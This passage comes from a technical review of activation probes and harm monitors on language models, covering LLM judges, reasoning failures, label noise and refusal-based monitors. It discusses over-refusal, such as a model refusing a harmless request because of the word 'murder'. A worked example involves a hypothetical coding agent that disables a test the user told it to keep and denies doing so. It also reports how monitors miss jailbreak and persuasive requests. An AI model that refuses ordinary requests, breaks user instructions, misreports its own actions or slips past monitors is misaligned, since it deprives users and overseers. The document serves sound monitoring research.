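Wiryadi did compare the probes with the models' output scores in a separate test on 147 real vulnerabilities of types absent from training. The probe had to score each vulnerable function above its repaired version, which avoids the threshold problem because only the order of the two scores matters. The written verdicts were nearly useless, since the models gave both versions the same verdict in 72% to 97% of cases. The table shows the share of pairs ordered correctly. For the prompted models, the score is the relative probability of YES and NO.

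| Model | Probe | Direct question | Question after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2% | 43.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2% | 49.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8% | 33.6% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63.4% | 50.3% | 56.2% |

The probe did better in every row, but its lead over the version with written reasoning was statistically significant for only one model, DeepSeek-Coder. When asked directly, that model ranked only 33.6% of pairs correctly, well below chance. Reversing its ranking would get up to 66.4% right, more than the probe's 60.8%, though the true figure may be lower because Wiryadi counted ties as errors. The probe learned from labelled examples which direction means "vulnerable", so a fair comparison would use the same examples to choose the margin's sign.

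In the main comparisons, Wiryadi tests the probes only against prompted answers, not against a baseline that uses only the text of the code. An easy baseline to add would be a rule that picks the shorter function as the vulnerable one. It might do fairly well, because security repairs often insert a check on the input. Until someone tests such a rule, the results support the claim that the probes beat these models' direct answers, but not the claim that the probes detect the models' assessment of security.

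### Preferences of LLM judges

Developers often use language models to decide which of two answers is better. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 50 of these LLM judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

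The first figure already includes a kind of threshold repair. A judge may favour whichever answer comes first, which adds a constant c to its margin for the first answer. If the better answer would lead by s without this bias, the margin is s + c when it comes first and −s + c when it comes second. Subtracting the second margin from the first gives 2s, which removes c. Mukherjee and Sitaram scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel this bias. Accuracy fell slightly, from 48.3% to 45.6%, so this bias can't explain the judges' failure.

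But a text baseline explains much of the probes' success. On LLMBar, a rule that picks the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time. The probes beat the judges' verdicts by 39 percentage points but beat this rule by less than 5. A simpler type of probe, which uses only the provisional verdict readable at each layer, reached 75.8%, below the rule. On RewardBench 2, another benchmark where length predicts the label, the length rule reached 96% and the better of the two probes 90.7%.

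Mukherjee and Sitaram tested whether the probes had learned anything besides length. They used regression to predict each input to the probe from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and trained the probe on the part these features couldn't predict. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. On a set of pairs balanced for length, the simpler probe reached 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%. The activations therefore contain information about human preferences that these features don't explain, but much less than the original 84.6% suggests. The regression also can't remove the effect of surface features they didn't measure.

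The gain from probing depended strongly on the benchmark. Across eight benchmarks, probes improved on the judge's verdicts most where answer length best predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). On JudgeBench, where length barely predicts the label, the simpler probe was right 54.0% of the time and the order-averaged verdict 54.5%. Probes also gave no advantage on two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a probe on seven of the benchmarks and tested it on the one left out, it was more accurate than the verdict on only one benchmark.

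They also used the size of the judge's margin as a measure of confidence, to decide which verdicts to trust. On LLMBar, the margin scored 0.431 and the probe's confidence scored 0.822, where 0.5 is chance. On JudgeBench, the margin did slightly better than the probe's confidence, scoring 0.567 against 0.555.

Even when a probe predicts the labels better than the judge's output does, it hasn't necessarily found a hidden decision. The labels record which answer people preferred, not the judge's own decision, which is the verdict it wrote.

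### Where reasoning goes wrong

In the last case, a rule based only on the length of the text did better than the probes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a model's solution to a maths problem becomes impossible to rescue. They split each solution into steps and had the model write several new continuations from many points along it. They defined the step as the first one after which no more than 10% of continuations from any later point reached the right answer. A sign error that the model never corrects would be a typical example.

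These steps usually come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared the probes with a rule that always picks the same relative position. If the best position is 75% of the way through, the rule picks step 15 in a solution with steps numbered 0 to 20. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the target.

For Qwen3-4B, the rule was correct 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a probe trained to find the step. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. For Qwen3-8B, the rule was correct 50.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for a probe that predicted the chance of recovery at each step. Adding statistics about the model's next-token probabilities lowered the probe's accuracy to 40.5%. These probes did worse than the rule even though they were small transformer networks, which are more flexible than linear probes.

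The activations may still contain some information about the step. When Subhnil and colleagues averaged five of the 4B probes, the combination beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one training setup, but not clearly under another. The labels were noisy because they came from only 4 to 16 continuations per point. Because of an error in extracting the activations, the position read for the last step belonged to an earlier step in about half of the solutions.

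A related probe, trained to predict whether the final answer was correct, did better, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues had decided beforehand to credit a probe with using the activations only if it beat the best such baseline by 0.05, and this one did not. Combining the probe's score with the text features improved on the features alone by about 0.04, so the probe was not completely redundant.

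The choice of baseline determined that outcome. The text classifier used boosted decision trees, which can combine features nonlinearly. Logistic regression on the same eleven features reached only 0.755 and 0.738. Against that baseline, the probe's lead would have been 0.059 and 0.071, enough to pass for both models.

Free-form reasoning has no single YES or NO margin. The nearest equivalent is the probability the model gave each token it wrote. Subhnil and colleagues used these probabilities as a baseline only when distinguishing problems the model could never solve from those where one step ruined the solution. They did not test whether the probabilities alone could find the failing step or predict a wrong answer.

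*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests a probe that predicts whether a language model is sensitive to a misleading shortcut in physics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies, but only 0.033 higher than the 0.727 reached by a baseline fitted to the entropy of the model's output. Entropy here measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With 135 groups of related problems, the 95% interval for the 0.033 difference ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be clearly better than the entropy baseline or somewhat worse.

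## Counting false alarms and missed decisions

A probe can beat every baseline in the previous section and still make many errors that don't show up in its scores. When the model supplies the labels, the scores measure only how often the probe agrees with the model. An auditor who has an independent reference for the same cases can work out how many of the probe's errors come from the labels and how many come from the probe itself.

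### Errors in the labels and errors in the probe

Suppose an auditor has records of 1,000 sessions with a coding agent, and wants to find those in which it disabled a failing test that the user had told it to keep. Three variables describe each session:

- T, the reference, is 1 if the environment log shows that the agent disabled such a test.
- L, the model-supplied label, is 1 if the agent says yes when the auditor asks whether it did.
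- S is 1 if the probe flags the session.

According to the log, 100 of the sessions are real cases. The agent admits to 80 of them and denies 20. It also says yes in 45 of the other 900 sessions, for instance after removing an outdated test with the user's permission. The auditor trained the probe on the agent's answers in earlier sessions. In these 1,000, the probe flags 90% of the sessions where the agent says yes and 5% of those where it says no.

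Converting these rates into errors against the log requires assuming that S depends on T only through L. That is, among sessions where the agent gave the same answer, the probe flags real cases and harmless ones equally often. The table shows expected counts, so some are fractions.

| Log | Agent's answer | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Yes | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Real | No | 20 | 1 | 19 |
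| Harmless | Yes | 45 | 40.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless | No | 855 | 42.75 | 812.25 |

The probe scores better against the agent's answers than against the log. It flags 112.5 of the 125 sessions where the agent answered yes, a recall (true positive rate) of 90%. It raises 156.25 flags in total, so its precision against the answers is 72%. Against the log, it finds 73 of the 100 real cases, which gives a recall of 73% and a precision of 47%.

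The probe raises 83.25 false alarms. Of these, 40.5 come from the labels, because the agent wrongly said yes and the probe flagged the same sessions. The other 42.75 are in sessions where the agent correctly said no. Of the 27 missed decisions, 19 come from the agent's denials, and the other 8 are in sessions where the agent admitted to the decision but the probe didn't flag it. Mishra and colleagues measured a similar dependence in harm monitors that read the model just before it replies.

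Fitting the same labels more closely can remove only the probe's own errors. A probe that matched the agent's answers perfectly would have 100% recall and precision against the labels, but it would still raise 45 false alarms and miss 20 decisions when checked against the log, for 80% recall and 64% precision.

The same reasoning works for any rates. If the probe flags a share r of the sessions with a yes and a share q of those with a no, then

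recall against T = P(L=1 | T=1) · r + P(L=0 | T=1) · q,

false positive rate against T = P(L=1 | T=0) · r + P(L=0 | T=0) · q.

In the example, these are 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.73 and 0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.0925. Statisticians call recall minus the false positive rate Youden's J. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives

0.73 − 0.0925 = (0.8 − 0.05) · (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.6375.

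The probe's J against the log is therefore the labels' J (0.75) multiplied by the probe's J against the labels (0.85). Under this assumption, a probe cannot have a higher J than its labels.

The assumption may be wrong. For example, a correct admission might be easier to detect in the activations than a mistaken one, and the probe would then flag more of the correct ones. Even without the assumption, the totals limit the possible precision and recall. At most 45 of the 112.5 flagged sessions with a yes can be harmless, so at least 67.5 are real. Of the 43.75 flagged sessions with a no, between 0 and 20 are real. Recall is therefore between 67.5% and 100%, and precision is between 43% and 64%. Even the highest possible precision is below the 72% the auditor would report from the labels.

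The difference grows when real cases are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 sessions were real and all the rates stayed the same, the probe's precision would be 52% against the agent's answers but only 7% against the log. The agent would make about 50 false admissions and 8 true ones, and scoring against its answers would count the probe's agreement with any of them as correct.

### Random and systematic label errors

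A probe can be more accurate than its labels if the label errors are random, because the errors then tend to cancel out. The difference of class means shows why. Let d be the mean activation of the real cases minus that of the harmless ones. Of the sessions with a yes, 64% are real, compared with 2.3% of those with a no. If chance alone determines which real cases the agent denies and which harmless ones it admits to, the difference between the two labelled means is

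(0.64 − 0.023) · d = 0.617 · d.

This has the same direction as d, so with enough data the probe ranks sessions just as it would with correct labels. The signal is weaker, so an equally precise estimate requires roughly 1 / 0.617², or 2.6, times as many examples.

Suppose the agent wrongly says yes in exactly the sessions where it removed an outdated test with permission, and that a permitted removal adds a vector v to the activation, at right angles to d. The difference of means becomes 0.617 · d + 0.36 · v, because permitted removals make up 36% of the sessions with a yes. A real violation then scores 0.617|d|² higher than an ordinary harmless session, and a permitted removal scores 0.36|v|² higher. If v is more than about 1.3 times as long as d, the probe ranks permitted removals above real violations. More data won't help, because every new batch contains the same mistake.

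The general results on noisy labels depend on similar conditions. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that labels flip independently, that the chance of a flip depends only on the true class, and that the chances for the two classes add up to less than 1. Let η be the probability that a session with a given activation is real, and η̃ the probability that the agent says yes. With the flip rates in the example, 0.2 for real cases and 0.05 for harmless ones,

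η̃ = 0.05 + 0.75 · η.

The order of the sessions stays the same, but the threshold moves. A probe that flags sessions when η̃ is above 0.5 flags only those with η above 0.6, so it misses sessions that are 50% to 60% likely to be real. Lowering the threshold on η̃ to 0.425 corrects this. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting errors on the two labels differently during training also corrects it (here, 0.575 for a yes and 0.425 for a no). Their guarantee is weaker if no linear classifier fits the data well. On a synthetic dataset, their methods were over 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted.

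Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, need only assume that each labelled group is a random mixture of real and harmless cases. They show that AUROC against the labels is then a linear function of AUROC against the reference. In the example,

AUROC against L = 0.617 · AUROC against T + 0.191.

The probe that ranks best against the labels therefore also ranks best against the reference, even if nobody knows the labels' error rates. The same holds for balanced error, the average of the probe's error rates in the two classes. Menon and colleagues present evidence that essentially no other measures have this property, so choosing a probe by precision or overall accuracy generally requires knowing how often the labels are wrong.

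An auditor with some reference data can use this formula to check whether the label errors are random. If they are, even a perfect probe has an AUROC of only 0.81 against the agent's answers. The probe in the example flags 90% of the sessions where the agent answered yes and 5% of those where it answered no, so its flags alone have an AUROC of 0.925. This is higher than random errors would allow, so the probe must have learned to predict some of the agent's mistakes.

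A better probe can look worse. Suppose a second probe flags 95% of real cases and 2% of harmless ones, whatever the agent answered:

| Probe | Recall against L | Precision against L | Recall against T | Precision against T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the agent's answers | 90% | 72% | 73% | 47% |
| Follows the log | 62% | 68% | 95% | 84% |

An auditor who had only the agent's answers would choose the wrong probe. The same problem occurs in medicine when researchers judge a new test against an imperfect older one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that the new test tends to look worse than it is if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and can look better than it is if they make the same errors. In an example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, the new test detects 80% of infections and the older test detects half.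 If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among infected patients, the new test appears to detect 96% of infections when judged against the older one.

The standard corrections for an imperfect reference don't solve this. Those in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* require that the reference's error rates are known and that its errors are independent of the test's. If the auditor assumed this independence for the first probe in the table, the probe's corrected recall would be about 140%, which is impossible.

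### Experiments with wrong labels

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested how different labelling errors affect accuracy. They fine-tuned a model to pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket, using 2,818 examples written and labelled by a language model. They replaced some labels with either a random wrong option or the one that models trained on clean labels most often confused with the right answer. They also trained a logistic regression, which is closer to a linear probe, on short sequences of words and characters. The table shows the change in accuracy on held-out items, in percentage points.

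| Share of labels corrupted | Replacement | Fine-tuned model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Random | −0.2 | −3.1 |
| 20% | Random | −3.4 | −6.9 |
| 20% | Most confusable | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 40% | Random | −8.7 | −19.5 |
| 40% | Most confusable | Not tested | −35.1 |

Errors that all pointed to the same wrong option did more damage than scattered ones. The figures for the fine-tuned model come from single runs, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Even the confusable errors were assigned to examples at random. The experiment did not test a model that makes the same mistake whenever a session has a certain feature, which could cause a different kind of damage.

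Random label errors can do more harm than a model's own errors. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared labels that a model had generated with randomly corrupted labels of the same accuracy. Llama models did substantially better when their prompts used the model-generated labels as examples. The paper suggests that these labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. But such labels may also repeat the model's blind spots, and an auditor can't tell from overall accuracy which cases they get wrong.

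Errors that depend on the individual case can also preserve the ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that a broad class of such errors leaves the order of η intact, so cases more likely to be real are also more likely to receive a positive label. The errors could preserve this order if the agent made most of its mistakes in borderline sessions, but not with the permitted removals, which always receive a positive label even though they are clearly harmless.

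### Estimating how common the decision is

Sometimes an auditor needs only the rate at which an agent disables protected tests. The share of sessions that the probe flags, 15.6%, is a poor estimate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. Rogan and Gladen gave the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Since

share flagged = recall · rate + false positive rate · (1 − rate),

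one can solve for the rate:

rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

If the auditor takes the probe's recall and false positive rate from the agent's answers, the result is (0.15625 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 12.5%, which is how often the agent says yes. Using the rates from the log gives (0.15625 − 0.0925) / (0.73 − 0.0925), or 10%, which is the true figure. The correction removes the probe's errors relative to the source of the rates, so using rates from the agent's answers leaves the agent's own errors in place.

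*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same formula to correct the verdicts of LLM judges, and estimates both rates from a separate set of cases with known true labels. This set needs enough cases of each class. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue, one dataset had only three labelled titles from outside the catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. In the coding example, if the auditor had checked only three harmless sessions and the probe had flagged one, the estimated false positive rate would be 33% and the corrected rate −45%.

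The denominator of the formula is Youden's J, so small errors in the rates matter more when J is small. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, also warns against using rates measured on one model to correct results for another. In the study, Mistral Large judged answers from two models. On maths questions, its J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, it was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In one of the comparisons that used the same rates for both models, the corrected estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. An auditor who measures a probe's error rates on a model organism and applies them to a deployed model takes the same risk.

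Fiedler found that another method, PPI++, was more stable when J was small. It starts from a random sample of cases that someone has checked and uses the probe only to adjust the result:

rate = rate in the sample + λ · (share flagged overall − share flagged in the sample),

where λ is a number chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose the auditor checks 200 sessions at random and finds 24 real cases (12%), and that the probe flagged 35 of the 200 (17.5%). The sample contains slightly more flagged sessions than the whole set does, so it probably contains too many real cases as well. With λ = 0.4, the estimate drops to 12% + 0.4 · (15.6% − 17.5%), or about 11.3%.

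### Checking what the probe passed

The log in the example covers every session, but often someone has to read each transcript to establish what happened, and the auditor can check only some of them. Checking the flagged transcripts is efficient, because 47 in every 100 are real, but it measures only precision. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited to Positive Results* that medical studies often have the same limitation, because doctors usually confirm the diagnosis only in patients who tested positive.

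*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to check only the cases a model flags. A language model labelled 35,618 job advertisements as remote or not remote. It wrongly labelled fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs, so a check of the jobs it called remote would have found very few errors. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8% more than comparable remote jobs that it caught. The model tended to miss jobs that mentioned remote work once in a long advertisement, and long advertisements were often for better-paid jobs. As a result, an analysis based on these labels underestimated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%.

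The coding probe's 27 misses are among about 844 unflagged sessions, a rate of 3.2%. A random check of 100 unflagged sessions would find about three misses on average, and has roughly a 3% chance of finding none. If the auditor finds exactly three, the 95% interval for the total number of misses is about 5 to 72. If the auditor has also confirmed the 73 real cases among the flagged sessions, recall could then be anywhere from 50% to 93%. Even if the check found no misses, there could still be about 25 among the unflagged sessions.

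It helps to divide the unflagged sessions into groups and check some groups more heavily than others. The agent said yes in 12 or 13 unflagged sessions, and on average 8 of these are real cases, so checking them all finds most of the probe's own misses with few checks. The 19 inherited misses are harder to find because they are among the 831 sessions where the agent said no and the probe raised no flag. If the auditor uses the remaining 87 or so checks there, they find two misses on average, and each counts as about 9.5 misses in the final estimate. The auditor can't skip this group, since the agent's answers and the probe's flags don't show where its misses are. Other information, such as a log of which files changed, might help locate them.

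The people who check the sessions shouldn't see the agent's answer or the probe's flag. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed its human labellers the judge's verdict, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards it. Farahat found a possible similar effect with pay. A reader's decisions about which jobs were remote tracked pay about three times as steeply when the reader could see the salary, although the difference was not conclusive.

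### The reference depends on the question

So far, T has recorded whether the agent disabled a test that the user had told it to keep. An auditor might instead want to know whether the agent decided to break the instruction. In some of the 20 sessions that the probe missed, the agent may have misread the instruction and believed that it could remove the test. Those sessions count as real cases in the log, even though the agent didn't decide to disobey. In some of the 45 harmless sessions that the probe flagged, the agent may have wrongly thought that the test was protected and disabled it anyway. In those sessions, the agent decided to break an instruction, although it didn't actually break one.

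If every answer accurately reported the agent's intention, L would be the right reference for this second question. The same 156.25 flags would then include 43.75 false alarms instead of 83.25, and the probe would miss 12.5 decisions instead of 27. But the log is correct for any of the 20 sessions in which the agent knew what it had done and lied, so neither source is enough to settle the question alone.

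*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of systems for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, distinguishes three requirements for a reference. It should be independent of the system's input data, it should be accurate, and it should measure what the system is meant to detect. An expert's marks on an X-ray can be an adequate reference for whether a dark area is visible in that image, but not for whether the patient has the disease. Similarly, a model's verdict on a proof may be a good reference for a probe of the model's judgement but a poor one for a probe of the proof's validity.

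Even a well-chosen reference contains mistakes. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used benchmarks are wrong. At that rate, a reference for 1,000 sessions would have 33 wrong entries, more than the 27 misses the auditor is trying to count. In Farahat's data, 86% of the jobs that the model seemed to have wrongly labelled as remote were remote according to their text, and the employer's entry was wrong. An auditor should therefore recheck the reference where the probe disagrees with it. The auditor should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agree, because corrections made only where they disagree would all favour the probe.

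## What goes wrong when the model's judgement is the standard

A probe used as a harm monitor can repeat the mistakes of the model it reads. A developer might run the monitor alongside a chat model to catch dangerous requests that the model would answer, so it is most useful when its classification differs from the model's. Zhao and colleagues proposed Latent Guard, a monitor of this kind, after finding that harmfulness and refusal are easiest to read at different tokens.

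Latent Guard takes a request's activation at the last token of the user's text and compares it with two mean activations, one over harmful requests that the model refused and one over harmless requests that it answered. At each layer, it measures how closely the activation's direction matches each mean, using cosine similarity. It flags the request if its similarity to the harmful mean, averaged over all layers, is at least as high as its similarity to the harmless mean. Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to classify unsafe requests, across several kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals).

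In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested this approach on 15 open-weight chat models from four developers. They compared 38 readers. Each reader combines a scoring method, a training set and a token position, which is either the last token of the user's text or the last template token before the reply. The methods included Latent Guard, linear probes, small neural networks and directions built to detect refusal.

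### Whether the score follows the model's own refusals

Most models refuse requests that look dangerous, so a monitor can score refused requests higher than answered ones without detecting the model's plan. Among harmful requests, Latent Guard, applied at the end of the user's text, ranked refused ones above answered ones with a median AUROC of 0.71. A classifier trained on the same 200 examples but using only the words of the request reached 0.62.

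Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_AB be the AUROC of A's monitor for A's refusals on these requests alone, and let π_BA be the same for B. Their disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1.

Suppose that A refuses the first two of four requests and answers the others, while B does the opposite.

| Request | Refused by | Shared score | B's own score |
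|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If both monitors give the shared score, A's monitor puts three of the four pairs in the right order, so π_AB is 0.75. B refused the opposite requests, so the same ranking gives a π_BA of 0.25, and Π is 0. Any shared score gives a Π of 0, because every pair it orders correctly for A is in the wrong order for B. If B's monitor gives the scores in the last column, it also orders three of its four pairs correctly, and Π rises to 0.5.

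For comparison, Mishra and colleagues computed Π for a direct measure of the plan, the probability that the model's reply would open with a word such as "Sorry", and it reached 0.45. On the same 1,048 requests, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.04 at the end of the user's text and 0.23 just before the reply. At the later position, the link to refusal appeared about halfway through the layers and grew stronger towards the output.

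A low Π doesn't prove that a score is independent of refusal. If part of the plan were the same in every model, a monitor could read that part and still have a Π of 0. Scores read at the end of the user's text were also least independent of refusal for harmless requests. In 6 of the 15 models, Latent Guard gave higher scores to the harmless requests that the model refused, even compared with requests that the other models refused equally often.

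### Comparing monitors at the same false-alarm rate

Every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new requests from the same sources as the training data, which was too little variation to identify the best one. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared them on 2,248 reworded requests. The 1,712 harmful ones used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The 536 harmless ones had either the same kind of jailbreak wrapping or a few violent-sounding words.

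To make the comparison fair, they set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 24 of the 536 harmless requests, so each monitor on that model could flag about 24 too. They then counted how many harmful requests each monitor flagged. The table shows medians over the 15 models, with Π computed on the reworded requests.

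| What flags the request | Harmful requests caught | Gain over refusal (points) | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | | |
| Latent Guard, end of user's text | 22.5% | −10.2 | 0.05 |
| Linear probe, end of user's text | 31.5% | −2.0 | 0.09 |
| Latent Guard, before the reply | 43.9% | +7.4 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe, before the reply | 30.1% | −2.5 | 0.12 |
| Probability of a refusal word | 31.4% | −1.2 | 0.49 |
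| Word-count classifier | 23.9% | −11.7 | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 32.7% | −0.4 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | +6.8 | 0 |

Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught a median of 44% of harmful requests across models, compared with 32% for refusal. The median gain within a single model was 7.4 points, less than the 12-point difference between those two medians, which can come from different models. The gain was clearly positive in 12 models and clearly negative in none.

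Using activations from the end of the user's text, the original Latent Guard ranked harmful requests above harmless ones with a median AUROC of 0.62. The word-count classifier reached 0.75 and did better in every model. It had been trained on 4,000 examples and Latent Guard on 200, but retraining Latent Guard on the same 4,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. A linear probe at the same position reached 0.809, so the activations contained more information than Latent Guard used. However, the probe was only slightly better than a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose numerical summaries of a text. That classifier reached 0.794.

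The choice of threshold may explain why such monitors looked better before. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on ordinary harmless requests, the linear probe flagged 72% of the persuasive harmful requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless requests, of which the models refused only 4.5%.

Three results suggest that the readers that beat refusal were reading the model's plan. Directions built from the model's own refused and answered requests caught about as many harmful requests as Latent Guard did before the reply. Across the 38 readers, those with a Π of at least 0.25 gained 4 to 10 points over refusal, while those with a Π of 0.18 or less gained at most 3, and none fell in between. Finally, more labels for harm made the linear probe before the reply worse, though they should have improved a probe that was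 already reading harm. Its gain fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 with 2,000, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

The best argument for these monitors is that a developer needs them for the requests that refusal misses. Refusal caught only 4.7% of the persuasive harmful requests. Most activation readers caught more, and some that read the end of the user's text caught up to 26%. The pooled result doesn't show this because refusal did much better on slang and misspellings. Readers trained on 500 or 2,000 examples per class also did well on harmless requests that used violent words. When the threshold was set using those requests alone, the linear probe at the end of the user's text beat refusal by 47 points, but it then flagged 59% of the harmless requests with jailbreak wrapping. The study did not include probes that combine several tokens. For a typical model, about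 24 harmless requests determined the threshold.

### Refusals that string matching misses

Even the gain before the reply depends on what counts as a refusal. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. When asked for statistics showing that blondes are less intelligent, Qwen3-8B replied, "There is no credible scientific evidence to support the claim". That reply contains no listed phrase, so they counted it as an answer.

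A monitor that flags this request appears to catch something the model missed. Of every 1,000 harmful reworded requests, the search counted 280 as refused by Qwen3-8B and 720 as answered. Latent Guard, run before the reply, flagged 93% of the first group (about 260) and 14% of the second (about 101). It therefore missed about 20 requests that the model had refused and added about 101 that the model had supposedly answered, a net gain of about 81. The whole gain comes from the second group, so it matters how many of those answers were really refusals.

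To estimate this, Mishra and colleagues had another language model read 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised replies, or refusals whose wording was not on the search's list. This sample covered answered requests in general, so they also read the openings of 12 replies to requests that Latent Guard had flagged. Two were refusals, about half were hedged or sanitised, and three or four complied fully. Latent Guard therefore caught some real compliance, but measuring how much would require judging the full replies.

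The search also counts some replies as refusals when they aren't. Of the 39 replies to persuasive requests that it labelled as refusals, only 17 were. The others often apologised and then gave partial help, and OLMoE-1B-7B often began with "As an AI" and then complied. If an auditor tested a refusal probe against these labels, a hedge that the probe correctly flagged would count as a false alarm, and an apology followed by help that it correctly left unflagged would count as a missed refusal.

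### Where the two errors come from

Better labels for the replies would still leave the errors that come from reading the plan. If the noise is zero in Mishra and colleagues' formula, score = a · judgement + b · plan + noise, a monitor with threshold t flags a request when

plan > (t − a · judgement) / b.

For example, if judgement and plan are scored from 0 to 1, with a = 0.2, b = 0.8 and t = 0.5, the monitor flags a harmless request that the model judges at 0.1 when the plan to refuse is above 0.6. It misses a harmful request that the model judges at 0.9 when the plan is below 0.4. The 0.8 difference in judgement moves the cut-off by only 0.2, so the monitor raises a false alarm whenever the model strongly over-refuses, and misses the harmful request whenever the model is willing to answer.

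Swapping the weights moves the cut-offs to 2.1 and −1.1, both outside the scale, so the monitor would pass the harmless request and flag the harmful one whatever the model was going to do.

Both errors occurred in the experiment. One harmless request asked for four synonyms for "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Gemma-3-12B refused because of that word, and Latent Guard flagged the request at the position before the reply. Llama-3-8B answered the same request, and its monitor didn't flag it. Gemma-3-12B also explained how people fabricate invoices when the user claimed to be preventing fraud, and Latent Guard missed the request at both positions. Llama Guard 3 missed it too, so an independent classifier can miss the same request. Of the 750 persuasive harmful requests, Qwen3-8B answered 568 that none of the three monitors flagged.

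Labels based on refusal would teach a probe both errors, but labels from outside the model can have nearly the same effect. The models refused 94% of ordinary harmful requests and 1% of ordinary harmless ones, so labels for harm and labels for refusal were almost the same. When Latent Guard, applied before the reply, was trained on 4,000 requests labelled by their source, regardless of the model's behaviour, it followed refusal about as closely (Π of 0.41) as it had with the original 200.

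### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A monitor that reads the model's judgement instead of its plan avoids copying the model's refusals, but the judgement can also be wrong. Llama-3-8B answered the request about synonyms, yet Latent Guard, reading at the end of the user's text, flagged it, apparently because of the word "murder". *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured how often probes confuse legitimate and harmful requests about the same subject. For example, requests about deploying malware and requests about analysing it during an authorised investigation share much of their vocabulary.

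For each of five models, Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means probe on 100 plainly harmful and 100 everyday requests, then set its threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. Schwarz then applied each probe unchanged to matched pairs, in which a harmful and a harmless request had the same topic and similar phrasing. The main test used 70 of the 450 pairs.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, pairs | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Pairs in right order |
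|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 58 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 of 70 | 69 of 70 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 of 70 | 57 of 70 | 65 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 of 70 | 68 of 70 | 65 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 of 70 | 48 of 70 | 65 |

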